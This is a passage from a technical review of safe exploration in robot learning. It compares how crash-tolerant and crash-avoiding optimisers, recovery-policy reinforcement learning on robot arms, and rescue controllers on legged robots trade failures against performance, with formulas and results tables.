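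*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a bare crash report is useful. In its method, CrashPBO, a person watches the robot and says which of two trials was better, instead of giving a numerical score. The person can also report a crash, and the software then ranks that trial below every successful one. On simulated functions, adding crash reports reduced the share of trials that crashed from 30% to 11%. Average performance barely changed, rising from 0.85 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The crash reports therefore mainly taught the learner to avoid more crashes. This helps a learner that would otherwise keep crashing, but it is a weak reason to allow the first crash.

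On a real pendulum that had to swing itself upright, CrashPBO failed in 4 of 20 trials, compared with 8 of 20 without crash reports and 9 of 20 with random settings. With a small weight added, the failure counts were 6, 8 and 12. These are single runs, so the differences could be due to chance.

A learner may also find good settings without crashing at all. von Rohr, Stenger and colleagues (2024), in *Local Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning with Crash Constraints*, tuned the water-level controller of a real set of connected tanks. Their learner moves in small steps from a working setting. If a trial crashes, the software fills in a pessimistic stand-in for the missing cost:

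stand-in cost = max(predicted cost at the crash, predicted cost at the current setting) + 3σ

where σ is the model's uncertainty at the crash. If the two predictions are 0.6 and 0.5 and σ is 0.1, the stand-in is 0.9. This is bad enough to steer the search away, but close enough to the other values to avoid the cliff that a fixed penalty creates.

A trial counted as a crash if any tank reached a maximum level, which triggered an automatic stop. With the maximum at 7.5 litres, the learner improved the controller by about 33% in 33 trials without a crash. With the maximum at 6.1 litres, it crashed three times and achieved a similar result. The tighter limit caused these crashes, not riskier exploration, and they brought no visible gain. In a third run, which tuned five settings together, performance improved by about 50%, again without a crash. Crashes matter more when the best settings lie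 beside the crash region, as they did for Solo.

### Compared with a zero-failure method

The simulated tests of EIC² included SafeOpt, which tries to avoid every failure. The table shows the average share of safe trials over 100 runs of 100 trials each. PIBU also learns only whether a trial failed, but it expands its search gradually from the starting point.

| Method | What a failure reveals | Two settings | Six settings | Ten settings |
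|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIC² | Only that it happened | 79% | 69% | 78% |
| PIBU | Only that it happened | 96% | 81% | 86% |
| EIC | How far the trial broke the limit | 75% | 48% | 93% |
| SafeOpt | Had no failures | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |

With two settings to tune, the search space consisted of two safe squares and two unsafe ones, and the safe squares touched only at a corner. SafeOpt never left the region where it started, so it could not find better settings elsewhere. EIC² accepted about 21 failures per run and searched more widely. This test compares strictness and tolerance directly, but the layout favours tolerance and the failures had no consequences.

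More information per failure did not consistently help. EIC used the true limit and measurements of how far each failed trial exceeded it. It came closer than EIC² to the best possible result with two and ten settings, but not with six, where more than half of its trials failed.

SafeOpt's record of avoiding failures also depends on its statistical model. When Menn and colleagues gave it a correct model of their test functions, it crashed rarely, but the settings it found were no better than those found by random search. On functions where the model was only approximate, as it would be for a real machine, SafeOpt crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO, which has no safety guarantee. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) also reports a test in which SafeOpt was meant to avoid all violations but had some.

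The method proposed in that paper lets the user choose a tolerated violation rate, much like choosing B/T. It kept to the chosen rate at every level tested, and a higher rate led to better final settings. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) found the same trade-off in work motivated by medicine, where the learner can fall back on the standard treatment. These results are better evidence for tolerance than the failure-budget benchmarks, because each compares a single method at several levels of permitted failure. However, the gain is in the quality of the final settings, and neither paper weighs it against any harm from the violations.

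### Broken bits and harmless stops

In the failure-budget method, Γ is either 0 or 1, so a drill that breaks its bit uses up one failure, and so does a drill that stops harmlessly because a sensor cut the power. One of Marco and colleagues' tests had an even milder kind of failure. The learner was shrinking a neural network and "failed" whenever the result was larger than 15 kilobytes. Fiedler and colleagues point out that even a robot crash can mean either a destroyed robot or just an unsuccessful run.

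Counting failures without weighing their severity can steer a learner towards the worse kind. Suppose two settings are equally promising, but one has a 30% chance of a harmless stop, with a loss of 1 unit, and the other has a 5% chance of breaking a bit, with a loss of 100. The expected losses are 0.3 and 5 units, but a learner that only counts failures will choose the second setting because it fails less often. A budget of ten failures limits the total damage only if the designer knows the most damage a single failure can do.

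Limiting the number of failures works well when all failures are about equally bad. In Menn and colleagues' experiments with a real Crazyflie quadrotor, three people each tuned a backflip over 15 trials, with two or three crashes each. The median crashed trial took 75 seconds, including the reset, and the median successful one took 25. Ignoring wear, each crash added as much time as two successful trials, so allowing it was worthwhile only if it saved at least that many. But their definition of a crash includes any behaviour the user strongly dislikes. With a small self-balancing robot, the user reported three "crashes" on a ramp because the robot turned too slowly. A single limit covering both kinds of failure would have counted each of these the same as a quadrotor hitting the floor.

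Xu, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *VABO*, limited the total severity of failures instead of their number. They tuned a simulated cooling system by adjusting a valve and two fan speeds to reduce its power use. The refrigerant leaving the compressor was supposed to stay below 331 kelvin. A brief, slight overshoot does little harm, but a large one can damage the machine. They therefore squared each trial's overshoot and set a budget for the sum. A budget of 10 allows ten overshoots of 1 kelvin or one of about 3.2 kelvin.

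Before each trial, the algorithm checks that the charge will probably fit within what is left:

P( s² ≤ βR ) ≥ 1 − ε

Here R is the remaining budget, β is the share of it that one trial may use, and ε is a small accepted risk. Suppose β is 1, ε is 0.05, and the model predicts a temperature of 330 kelvin with an uncertainty of 2. With 10 units left, the temperature limit is 334.2 kelvin. The probability of staying below it is 0.98, so the algorithm allows the trial. With 1 unit left, the limit drops to 332 kelvin and the probability falls to 0.84, so the algorithm rejects the trial.

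Xu and colleagues tested their learner with budgets of 0, 10 and 20 against EIC-style search, which ignores the size of violations, and SafeOpt, which Berkenkamp and colleagues had used on a drone. With a budget of 10, their learner cut power use by about 9% in 20 steps. It improved much faster than SafeOpt and slightly faster than EIC-style search, which exceeded the same budget more than tenfold. Doubling the budget to 20 brought little further benefit. Even with a budget of zero, their learner beat SafeOpt, probably because SafeOpt uses many trials to enlarge its safe region in directions that turn out not to matter. Some of the apparent disadvantage of strict avoidance therefore came from SafeOpt's inefficient search.

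The severity budget is still only as reliable as the model's predictions, and the small risks accepted in each trial add up. The method also requires a measure of how severe each violation was. A thermometer provides this for a cooling system that keeps running, but Solo's failed jumps returned no current reading. To weight those crashes by severity, someone would have to inspect the robot after each one and enter the value by hand.

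## Robot arms that hand over control before a violation

A failure budget counts violations after they happen. A robot can also estimate the risk before each action and switch to a safer controller when the risk is too high. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses a *task policy* that pursues only the reward and a *recovery policy* that tries only to avoid violations. A neural network called a *safety critic* estimates the risk of each proposed action, and the recovery policy takes over when the estimate is too high.

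### The critic and the handover

The critic learns a discounted chance of future violation:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here c is 1 if the state s is a violation and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the robot would take there. The discount γ applies only to risk, and reward has its own discount. Training adjusts the network until its estimate for each recorded step is close to the right-hand side. A violation k steps ahead with probability p adds p·γᵏ to the estimate. The factor (1 − c) stops the sum at the first violation because the run ends there.

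The robot carries out the task policy's proposed action if the estimate for that action is at most a threshold ε. Otherwise, the recovery policy acts.

One of the simulated tasks used a γ of 0.8 and an ε of 0.3. A collision that is sure to happen in five steps scores 0.33 and triggers a handover, while one that is sure to happen in six steps scores 0.26 and does not. But an action with a 30% chance of a collision on the next step, and no danger after that, scores only 0.24 and goes ahead. γ and ε therefore determine both how early the recovery policy takes over and how much risk the robot accepts.

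After a handover, the task policy has to learn from an action it did not choose. Suppose it proposes moving right, into a wall, and the recovery policy moves the arm left. For the task policy's training, Thananjeyan and colleagues pair the proposed action, "right", with the result of moving left. Although the arm did not move right, this record is accurate about the proposal, because proposing "right" in that spot does send the arm left. The task policy can then learn that the proposal is useless. The critic and the recovery policy learn from the arm's actual movement.

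Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task. Thananjeyan and colleagues describe a simulated agent that was trained with it in a maze. At first the agent headed straight for the goal and bounced back and forth as the recovery policy turned it away from the walls. Later it found its way around the walls with few handovers. Handovers can still bias what an agent learns, however.

### Six simulated tasks and a surgical robot

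In three of the six simulated tasks, a point moved across a flat area with obstacles or walls. The fourth was a maze that the agent saw only as an image. In the other two, a gripper had to pull a red block from among others without tipping any of them, and in one of these, another arm also moved through the workspace. Every violation ended the run.

The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. Guided by an overhead camera, the robot had to bring its instrument tip within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles.

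| Task | What counted as a violation | Violating steps in the earlier data | Training violations with recovery already active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Hitting an obstacle or boundary | 455 of 8,000 | Few or no violations |
| Navigation 2 | Hitting an obstacle or boundary | 778 of 8,000 | Few or no violations |
| Maze | Hitting a wall | 1,163 of 10,000 | 83–86% |
| Maze from images | Hitting a wall | 3,466 of 20,000 | 58–72% |
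| Block extraction | Tipping a block by 15 degrees or more | 363 of 20,000 | 95–98% |
| Block extraction, moving arm | Tipping a block or hitting the arm | 896 of 20,000 | 27–55% |
| Surgical robot | Touching an obstacle | 649 of 6,000 | 0% |

The ranges in the last column cover two kinds of recovery policy. The *model-free* kind is a network trained to pick the action with the lowest estimated risk. The *model-based* kind uses a learned model of the robot's motion to simulate short sequences of actions, and picks the one with the lowest total risk.

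Thananjeyan and colleagues compared their method with six rivals in simulation. One ignored safety altogether, and one subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. The other four (LR, SQRL, RSPO and RCPO) used the same kind of critic, trained on the same earlier data, but had a single policy pursue reward and safety together. The score was

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

counted over the whole of training. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in the simulated tasks, averaged over ten runs. On the surgical robot it scored 3 times as high, but the only rivals there were LR and the method that ignored safety, with three runs each. (The project's web page gives larger figures, of up to 80 and 12 times, which differ from the published ones.)

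A score 20 times as high does not mean a robot is 20 times as safe. A robot with 99 successes and 4 violations scores 20, while one with 49 successes and no violations scores 50. The score changes most when violations are rare, and a light touch counts the same as a hard collision. The averages also obscure some weaker results. The model-free recovery policy did much worse than the model-based one at extracting blocks, and when the moving arm was present, a competing method completed the task more often.

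The last column of the table shows where the safeguard failed. In the block task without the moving arm, the recovery policy was nearly always in control when a block tipped, so the critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy either took over too late or couldn't keep the block from tipping. On the surgical robot, the critic didn't detect the danger before any of the collisions, so the recovery policy never took over, and a better one would not have prevented them.

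### The contact that comes first

The critic can detect danger from the start of training because it has already learned from examples of violations. To collect these examples on the surgical robot, the researchers placed the instrument at random positions and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. For the block tasks, they guided the gripper to the red block and added random errors when it was close enough to topple something.

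Recovery RL therefore moves contact to an earlier, controlled stage rather than eliminating it. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that collecting this data means violating the constraints, but a person can supervise the process. In the inequality for when tolerance is worthwhile, supervision can lower both q, the chance that a contact turns severe, and C, the harm when it does. The published score omits these early violations. The omission matters little when comparing Recovery RL with the four methods that used the same data, but it favors Recovery RL over the two that had none.

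The robot also learned more about danger from violations in the early stage than from those during the task itself, as we would expect from the argument about delayed exposure. In the block task, performance fell sharply when the researchers skipped the early stage, but much less when they kept it and stopped updating the critic and recovery policy afterwards.

The method may not need many violations either. It still worked well in the block task with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000. If the share of violations stayed the same, only about 18 of those 1,000 steps were violations.

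### Drawing the line at dead ends

A low threshold makes the robot cautious, but can also keep it out of states that are dangerous only to a beginner. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a new driver who runs off narrow roads several times, decides they are dangerous and never practises on them again. The driver could keep practising with an instructor who could steer the car back in time.

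Their method's critic estimates the risk if the recovery policy takes over immediately after the proposed action. Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk if the robot carries on as it currently behaves, which includes the mistakes of a half-trained task policy. With the best possible recovery policy, the only states that still carry a risk by the new measure are *dead ends*, which Thomas and colleagues call irrecoverable because no policy can avoid a violation from there.

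Suppose nothing in the environment is random and every dead end leads to a violation within H steps. An action that leads to a safe state then has a risk of 0, because the recovery policy can avoid violations from there forever. An action that leads into a dead end has a risk of at least γᴴ. A robot limited to actions with a risk below γᴴ can therefore take every safe action and no others. If γ is 0.8 and H is 5, the threshold is 0.33.

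Under these ideal conditions, every safe action has a risk of 0, so the designer could lower the threshold from 0.33 to 0.05 without ruling any of them out. With Recovery RL's critic, the same change would rule out every safe state that the task policy still handles badly.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods in five simulated tasks in which a robot had to reach a goal without entering marked areas. They adjusted the thresholds to make the finished policies about equally safe.

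| Task | Reward, Recovery RL | Reward, dead-end method | Training violations, Recovery RL | Training violations, dead-end method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 2.8 | 2.9 | 311 | 119 |
| DynamicEnv | 7.5 | 20.8 | 92 | 86 |
| PointGoal1 | 1.2 | 14.1 | 408 | 236 |
| CarGoal1 | 1.8 | 15.4 | 1,006 | 786 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 546 | 706 |

The dead-end method earned far more reward in three tasks and had fewer violations in four. In PointGoal1, a learner with no safety mechanism earned slightly less reward (12.6) and had 12,375 violations. Much of the performance loss that seemed to come from strict avoidance in these tasks was therefore due to a misplaced safety boundary.

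Besides changing the boundary, Zhang and colleagues changed how the critic learns from earlier data and stopped updating it once the task began. Some violations still occurred, so the conditions of the proof did not hold. A boundary at the dead ends leaves no margin for error, so handing over one step late or making one mistake during recovery can cause a violation. The researchers set the threshold low to allow for this. Their method also needed dangerous situations in its earlier data, which consisted of one million steps from a learner without safety constraints and one million steps of random actions.

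This boundary gives the robot as much freedom as strict avoidance allows, but it still forbids mild contact if the designer marks contact as a violation. If the designer marked only breakage as a violation, the robot could enter a state where contact was inevitable, as long as it could still avoid breaking anything. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

### Softer contact when touching is the task

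An arm that plugs in a cable or follows a wall by touch has to make contact, so its designer has to limit the harm that contact does. In *SRL-VIC*, Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2024) at the Italian Institute of Technology trained a simulated Franka arm to push a peg through a maze without a camera. The task was modelled on laying electric cables inside walls. The channel was only 20 mm wider than the peg, and heavy loose balls lay in the way. The arm could touch the walls any number of times, and a violation occurred only when the contact force exceeded a limit.

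The arm's controller made it behave like a damped spring:

force = K · (position error) + D · (velocity error)

The position error is the distance between the arm and its target point, K is the stiffness, and D is the damping. If a wall stops the peg 3 cm short of its target, the arm presses it against the wall with 9 N at a stiffness of 300 N/m and with 30 N at 1,000 N/m. SRL-VIC lets the task policy choose a stiffness in this range along with each movement, and it adds the critic and recovery policy from Recovery RL. Softer contact mainly reduces c, the cost of each mild incursion in the inequality for when tolerance is worthwhile.

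The researchers compared this with three alternatives, each trained three times for 1,500 runs. An arm with a fixed stiffness of 300 N/m exceeded the force limit least often, but it got stuck at the balls because it could not push hard enough. SRL-VIC had the second-fewest violations and the most successes. It learned to be stiff in the direction of travel and soft to the sides, and to stiffen further when it met an obstacle. An arm with variable stiffness but no recovery policy did better overall than either arm with a recovery policy and fixed stiffness, so control over stiffness mattered more than the handover in this task.

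The finished policy completed all 100 simulated runs without exceeding the force limit. On a real arm, it completed four of five runs. After retraining with noise added to the simulated sensor readings, it completed all six. In a real maze with a new shape, it failed to find the exit but still kept the force below the limit. The critic probably transferred well because its only inputs were forces, torques and the proposed action, so it could not memorise where the walls were.

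A movement that looks safe at the start can become dangerous partway through if the peg slips or catches. In *Bresa*, Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani (2025) therefore moved the risk check into the fast control loop, where it can interrupt a movement before it finishes. They set the force limit at 30 N and trained in a similar simulated maze. Over 500 runs, Bresa averaged 165.6 violations and 81.6 successes across 12 repetitions. The same system with a check only at the start of each movement averaged 271.1 violations and 10.5 successes.

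Both versions learned from 50,000 earlier simulated steps, of which 6,034 exceeded the limit. This was about 36 times as many violations as Bresa had during training, and on a real arm they would have caused the largest part of the damage. SRL-VIC had needed only 185 violations in 40,018 steps. Bresa also does not use Recovery RL's relabelling. Because it often cuts movements short, it stores the part that the arm completed, which worked better in the researchers' early trials.

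### A force limit that tightens on contact

Low stiffness does not limit force by itself. If a policy asks the arm to move to a point 20 cm behind a wall, even a stiffness of 300 N/m produces 60 N. Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *SHaRe-RL*, limited the force directly, with a limit that shrinks as soon as the arm feels resistance:

F_limit = [ α_min + (1 − α_min) · e^(−F/θ) ] · F_max

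Here F is the measured force, F_max is the limit in free space, and the constants α_min and θ set how far and how fast the limit shrinks. The researchers set F_max to 30 N and chose the constants so that the force settles at 5 N on contact. For example, α_min could be 0.15 and θ about 1.27 N. If the arm first hits a rigid surface with 20 N, the limit drops to 4.5 N. The lower force then raises the limit to 5.2 N, and the next two limits are 4.9 N and 5.0 N.

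In 20 tests, the researchers commanded a real UR3e arm to push against a rigid stop with 20 N of force. The contact force took about 0.3 seconds on average to settle within 1 N of the 5 N target, so the limit controls sustained pressure better than the initial impact. Unlike a learned critic, the limit needs no earlier examples of violations.

The arm used this limit on contact force while it learned to insert an industrial connector with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 mm. After three hours of training, with demonstrations and corrections from a human operator, it succeeded in all 20 test runs. It took 3.5 seconds per insertion, compared with 4.5 for a human expert controlling the arm. The limit evidently left the arm enough freedom to learn the task well. The operator could also cause rare failures on purpose so that the policy learned to recover from them.

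### Unsafe events and broken parts on real arms

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) counted unsafe events while a real Franka arm learned to plug in a USB connector. These included using excessive force and entering forbidden areas above a motherboard. Their critic estimates its own uncertainty as well as the risk, and the recovery policy takes over if either is too high. Each method trained in three separate three-hour sessions.

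| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 56 | 71% |
| Penalty for violations | 37 | 70% |
| Recovery with an ordinary risk critic | 35 | 68% |
| Recovery with the new critic, risk only | 32 | 66% |
| Recovery with the new critic, risk and uncertainty (SEVI) | 15 | 83% |

An ordinary recovery system cut unsafe events by more than a third with little effect on final success. SEVI cut them by almost three quarters and had the highest success rate, so the extra unsafe contact in the other methods brought no visible benefit. The comparison does not include a robot that avoided all unsafe events, and Shithil and Liu do not guarantee that their robot will avoid them all.

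SEVI also depends on earlier training. Its critic learned from demonstrations of failures, and its recovery policy learned from 200 recoveries in which a person guided the arm away from near-failures. The researchers avoided training the recovery policy by trial and error because its mistakes would occur where damage was most likely.

The quality of the critic also mattered in *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), whose critic uses a learned model to predict what follows an action. Replacing it with Recovery RL's simpler critic increased failures in every environment tested, by 92% in the worst case.

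In *Models Matter*, Voigt and Haddadin (2026) counted damage directly, whereas unsafe events are only a stand-in for it. They had real Franka arms learn 22 insertion tasks with plugs, keys and sockets, and gave the learning algorithms increasing amounts of built-in knowledge about the robot and the task. The worst damage came when the policy commanded forces directly, over a range scaled to the task. One algorithm damaged or destroyed 26 objects and another 31. With three runs of 500 trials per task, that is roughly one object per 1,100 to 1,300 trials, so most failed insertions broke nothing. The next level of force control broke so many parts that the researchers did not run it on all the tasks.

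Rougher contact did not improve performance. With the better algorithm chosen for each task, policies that commanded forces succeeded in 27% of their final trials. Policies with the same level of built-in knowledge that commanded velocities through a spring-like controller succeeded in 29% and damaged fewer objects.

A third approach, called Tactile Skill, combined spring-like control with a fixed sequence of steps such as approach, contact and insertion, and learned only the settings. It solved all 22 tasks in under an hour each and caused no damage beyond normal wear. The robot touched the parts throughout training, so avoiding contact cannot explain the lack of damage. But spring-like control was only one of the method's advantages, since it also had far more knowledge about insertion built in.

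## Legged robots: frequent rescues and rare falls

A walking robot can leave its safe region without damage. Designers usually draw that region tightly around an upright stance, so a clumsy learner leaves it often, and a recovery policy steadies the robot and returns control to the learner. A fall, however, may break the hardware. For legged robots, choosing between strict avoidance and tolerance therefore means deciding both how far the learner may stray before a rescue and how many falls to accept. In the inequality for when tolerance is worthwhile, each rescue counts as a mild incursion, and q is the chance that the rescue ends in a fall.

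### A recovery controller on a real robot

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, trained a real Unitree A1, a 12.7 kg four-legged robot. They used a task policy and a recovery policy, as in Recovery RL, but switched between them using fixed limits instead of a learned risk estimate. The recovery policy takes over if the robot's body sinks below 0.2 m or rises above 0.3 m, tilts by more than about 15 degrees, or moves sideways or rolls too fast. They counted a fall only when the body was below 0.1 m.

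Deciding when to hand control back is harder than deciding when to take it. If the recovery policy returned control as soon as the robot was within its limits, the learner might immediately push it out again. The method therefore uses a simplified model of the robot's body to predict the next few steps with the learner in charge, and returns control only if none of the predicted states would trigger another rescue. The learner also loses one point of reward for every step under rescue, so training favors behavior that needs less rescuing.

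In simulation, Yang and colleagues varied both decisions while a heavier robot learned a "catwalk" gait, with its left and right feet close together. Each prediction step covers 0.016 seconds.

| Setting | Falls | Steps under rescue | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction before handing back | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 10 steps of prediction | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 20 steps of prediction | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
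| 10 steps, with the speed limits halved | 275 | 246,651 | 677 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

In this task, waiting longer at the end of a rescue before handing control back cut falls by almost two thirds and reduced the reward by about 6%. Starting rescues earlier, by halving the limits on sideways and rolling speed, prevented fewer falls and reduced the reward by more than half.

The real A1 learned three tasks. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022), Google's own account of the work, reports four falls.

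| Task | Training time | Falls | Share of steps under rescue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient walking | 45 min | 0 | 20%, falling to almost 0% | 34% less energy than a standard trot |
| Catwalk | 29 min | 0 | 6.8% in the first round | Feet 41% closer together |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 min | 4 | 82.5%, falling to 67.5% | Up to four hops in a row |

(The times add up to 102 minutes, although the paper's abstract gives 115.)

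These are very good results for a real robot, but the learner had a lot of help. It chose only features of the gait, such as stepping frequency and foot placement, and a conventional controller worked out the motor torques. For the balancing task, it had trained in simulation first. The researchers had adjusted the rescue limits on the real A1, using random actions, until the limits could keep the robot from falling, and the fall counts cover only the training that followed. The computer was too slow to run the predictions on the real robot, so each rescue lasted one second.

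The balancing result is the weakest evidence of how safe the learner is, because the recovery controller still controlled two thirds of the steps at the end. Falls can be rare because the learner has become safe or because it is rarely in control. Recovery RL also had no falls on the real robot in the first round of catwalk training, but its recovery policy controlled 75.6% of the steps.

### A safe region that grows

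Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, gave the learner more room as training went on. They worked with three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves only in a vertical plane; Ant, a simple four-legged robot; and a model of the Unitree Go1, a more realistic one. For the Go1, the distance from an upright stance is

D(s) = √( (z − 0.3)² + roll² + pitch² )

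where z is the height of the body in metres and the angles are in radians. The learner acts for itself while D is at most d, and otherwise a recovery policy trained in advance takes over. The radius d grows steadily from 0.05 to 0.20. At the start, a tilt of 3 degrees is enough to trigger a rescue, and by the end it takes about 11 degrees. The Go1 counts as fallen if it tilts by more than 60 degrees or its height leaves the range from 0.22 to 0.65 m.

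The researchers also trained the robots with a fixed radius, which gives a direct comparison of stricter and looser rules. Each figure is an average over ten runs from different random starting points.

| Size of safe region | Go1 falls | Go1 reward | Ant falls | Ant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 25% | 2,010 | 2,852 | 4 | 990 |
| Fixed at 50% | 390 | 5,409 | 8,233 | 1,322 |
| Fixed at 75% | 813 | 5,558 | 17,854 | 724 |
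| Fixed at 100% | 1,466 | 5,817 | 25,700 | 469 |
| Growing | 830 | 5,509 | 866 | 2,698 |

The strictest setting almost eliminated the Ant's falls, but the Ant hardly learned anything. Its reward of 990 is about what it would get for standing still, since it earns one point for each of the 1,000 steps it stays up. Looser fixed settings led to thousands of falls and no useful gait. Only the growing region produced a good gait, so the order in which the Ant gained freedom mattered more than the amount.

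For the Go1, the strictest setting earned less reward and led to more falls than the next one. Raising the setting beyond 50% added at most 8% to the reward, while falls nearly quadrupled. The shape of the region may explain part of that increase. A level body counts as fallen once it sinks 8 cm, and the 50% setting triggers a rescue at 7.5 cm. At the two larger settings, a level body reaches the fall height before any rescue begins. The region that grows during training passes the 8 cm mark about a fifth of the way through.

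### Crediting the right controller

Rescues also complicate learning. SafeExplorer builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm that improves a policy using runs the policy has just produced. If a recovery policy controls part of a run and the software treats those steps as the learner's own, it will adjust the learner for actions the recovery policy chose.

Daneshmand and colleagues remove this bias with a *masked gradient*. A gradient is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to increase the expected reward. With rescues in the run, it is

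∇J = E[ G · Σₜ 1(sₜ is in the safe region) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here G is the total reward of the run, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula counts the reward from the whole run but adjusts the learner only for its own steps. It is exact because the probability of a run is a product of factors, one for each action and each response of the environment. The learner's parameters appear only in the factors for its own actions, so the recovery policy's factors drop out.

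Suppose a learner has two parameters. The first sets its probability of taking a long stride when upright, currently 50%. The second sets its probability of bracing when tipping over, currently 10%. Each probability p is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is its parameter, so ∇ log π is 1 − p if the learner takes the action and −p if it doesn't. A short stride ends the run with a reward of 1. A long stride tips the robot out of its safe region, the recovery policy braces, and the run ends with a reward of 2.

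1. In a run with a long stride, the first step pushes the stride parameter up by 2 × 0.5 = 1. In a run with a short stride, it pushes the parameter down by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The average push is 0.25, which is the correct gradient.
2. In a run with a long stride, the second step belongs to the recovery policy. Without the mask, the software pushes the bracing parameter up by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, or 0.9 on average over both kinds of run. The correct gradient is 0, because the recovery policy braces whatever the learner would have done. The mask removes this push.

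A neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so a false push at the second step can also change how the robot walks when it is upright.

The bias depends on which action the software stores. If it stores the action the learner proposed, as Recovery RL does, that action has no effect on the result of the rescue, so the extra terms in the basic formula average out to zero and add noise rather than bias. Daneshmand and colleagues nonetheless describe this kind of relabelling as a source of bias in PPO. Importance sampling, the usual correction for data from another controller, divides by that controller's probability density for the action, which doesn't exist for a recovery policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

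Masking also keeps the learner from using the rescue steps, so SafeExplorer adds two other sources of information. The first is a value for each state that triggers a rescue, discounted for recovery time as in ReBound. Successful rescues average about 5 steps on HalfCheetah, which keeps 95% of the value of the state where the learner resumes, and 159 steps on Ant, which keeps only 20%. The second is training the learner to imitate the recovery policy, but only in rescues that succeeded.

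### Fewer falls than PPO

The main comparison with PPO again averages ten runs per robot.

| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Falls with SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| Reduction | 255 times | 43 times | 21 times |
| Reduction if the recovery policy's own training falls count | 21 times | 2.0 times | 2.8 times |
| Rescues that ended in a fall | 0.21% | 8.7% | 3.0% |

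SafeExplorer earned about the same reward as PPO on HalfCheetah, more on the Go1 and ten times as much on Ant. These robots did not need thousands of falls to learn to walk well.

The fourth row makes the result less impressive, because the Ant fell 17,723 times while its recovery policy was learning to stabilise it, about 20 times as often as the learner that the policy later protected. Daneshmand and colleagues reply that this stage can be done in simulation or in a controlled rig, and that many training runs can share one recovery policy. If 40 runs share it, the reductions return to 200, 29 and 18 times.

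On Ant, the masked gradient reduced falls only when the learner also imitated successful rescues. The biased version without the mask fell 4,505 times. With the mask alone, the count rose to 50,011, and with the mask and the new values it was 35,481. Adding imitation to both brought it down to 866. The imitation also depended on the mask. In a separate test of imitation without the new values, the Ant fell 662 times with the mask and 24,584 times without it.

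Correcting the bias did not always increase the reward. Without the mask, the Go1 earned 9% more reward than with the full method but fell more than three times as often, and HalfCheetah earned 27% more but fell 11 times as often. A designer who doesn't mind falls might prefer the biased version for these two robots.

### How reliable a rescue has to be

The last row of the table gives values for q. A rescue on Ant was more than 40 times as likely to end in a fall as one on HalfCheetah. With the illustrative costs used earlier, of 1 unit for a mild incursion and 500 for a severe one, the expected cost of a rescue is

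- 1 + 0.0021 × 500 = about 2 units for HalfCheetah
- 1 + 0.030 × 500 = about 16 units for the Go1
- 1 + 0.087 × 500 = about 45 units for Ant

If the benefits of tolerance were worth 10,000 units, a designer could allow about 4,900 rescues on HalfCheetah, 630 on the Go1 and 220 on Ant. Failed rescues account for about half of the harm on HalfCheetah and 98% on Ant.

These failure rates are rough. Daneshmand and colleagues measured them by replaying the recovery policy from every state in which it had been activated during one training run per robot. Multiplying the rates by the number of rescues in those runs gives about 170 falls for HalfCheetah, 1,400 for Ant and 2,800 for the Go1. All three are well above the averages in the table, so the true rates during training may have been lower.

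The learner can also change q. On Ant, the same recovery policy saved the robot in 91% of cases when the learner imitated successful rescues and in 70% when it didn't. The imitating learner also needed fewer than half as many rescues. It seems to have learned to get into trouble less often, and in ways the recovery policy could still correct. These results again come from one run of each kind.

Experiments on a fourth simulated robot, the two-legged Walker2D, show what happens when the recovery policy isn't good enough. The researchers collected 200 states from which the robot would almost certainly fall without help, and counted how many of them each of three recovery policies could recover from. They then trained learners with each policy.

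| Recovery policy | Training falls | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Saves 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| None | 37,954 | 848 |
| Saves 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| Saves 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

A recovery policy that saved nearly three quarters of hopeless cases produced three times as many falls as having none, and the robot learned almost nothing. Each departure from a tight safe region handed control to a poor controller, so the rescues themselves became the main danger. Even the best recovery policy cost a quarter of the reward. The researchers recommend testing a recovery policy on such states before training begins, which takes little time and needs no learner. (These percentages are not comparable with the values of q above, because many ordinary rescues begin in states that are less desperate.)

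The trigger also has to suit the robot, because a low q does not help with falls that the trigger misses. With an earlier distance formula, 61% of Walker2D's falls came in runs where no rescue began. The collapsing robot hit the ground before the formula counted it as outside its safe region.

### Robots that fall and stand up again

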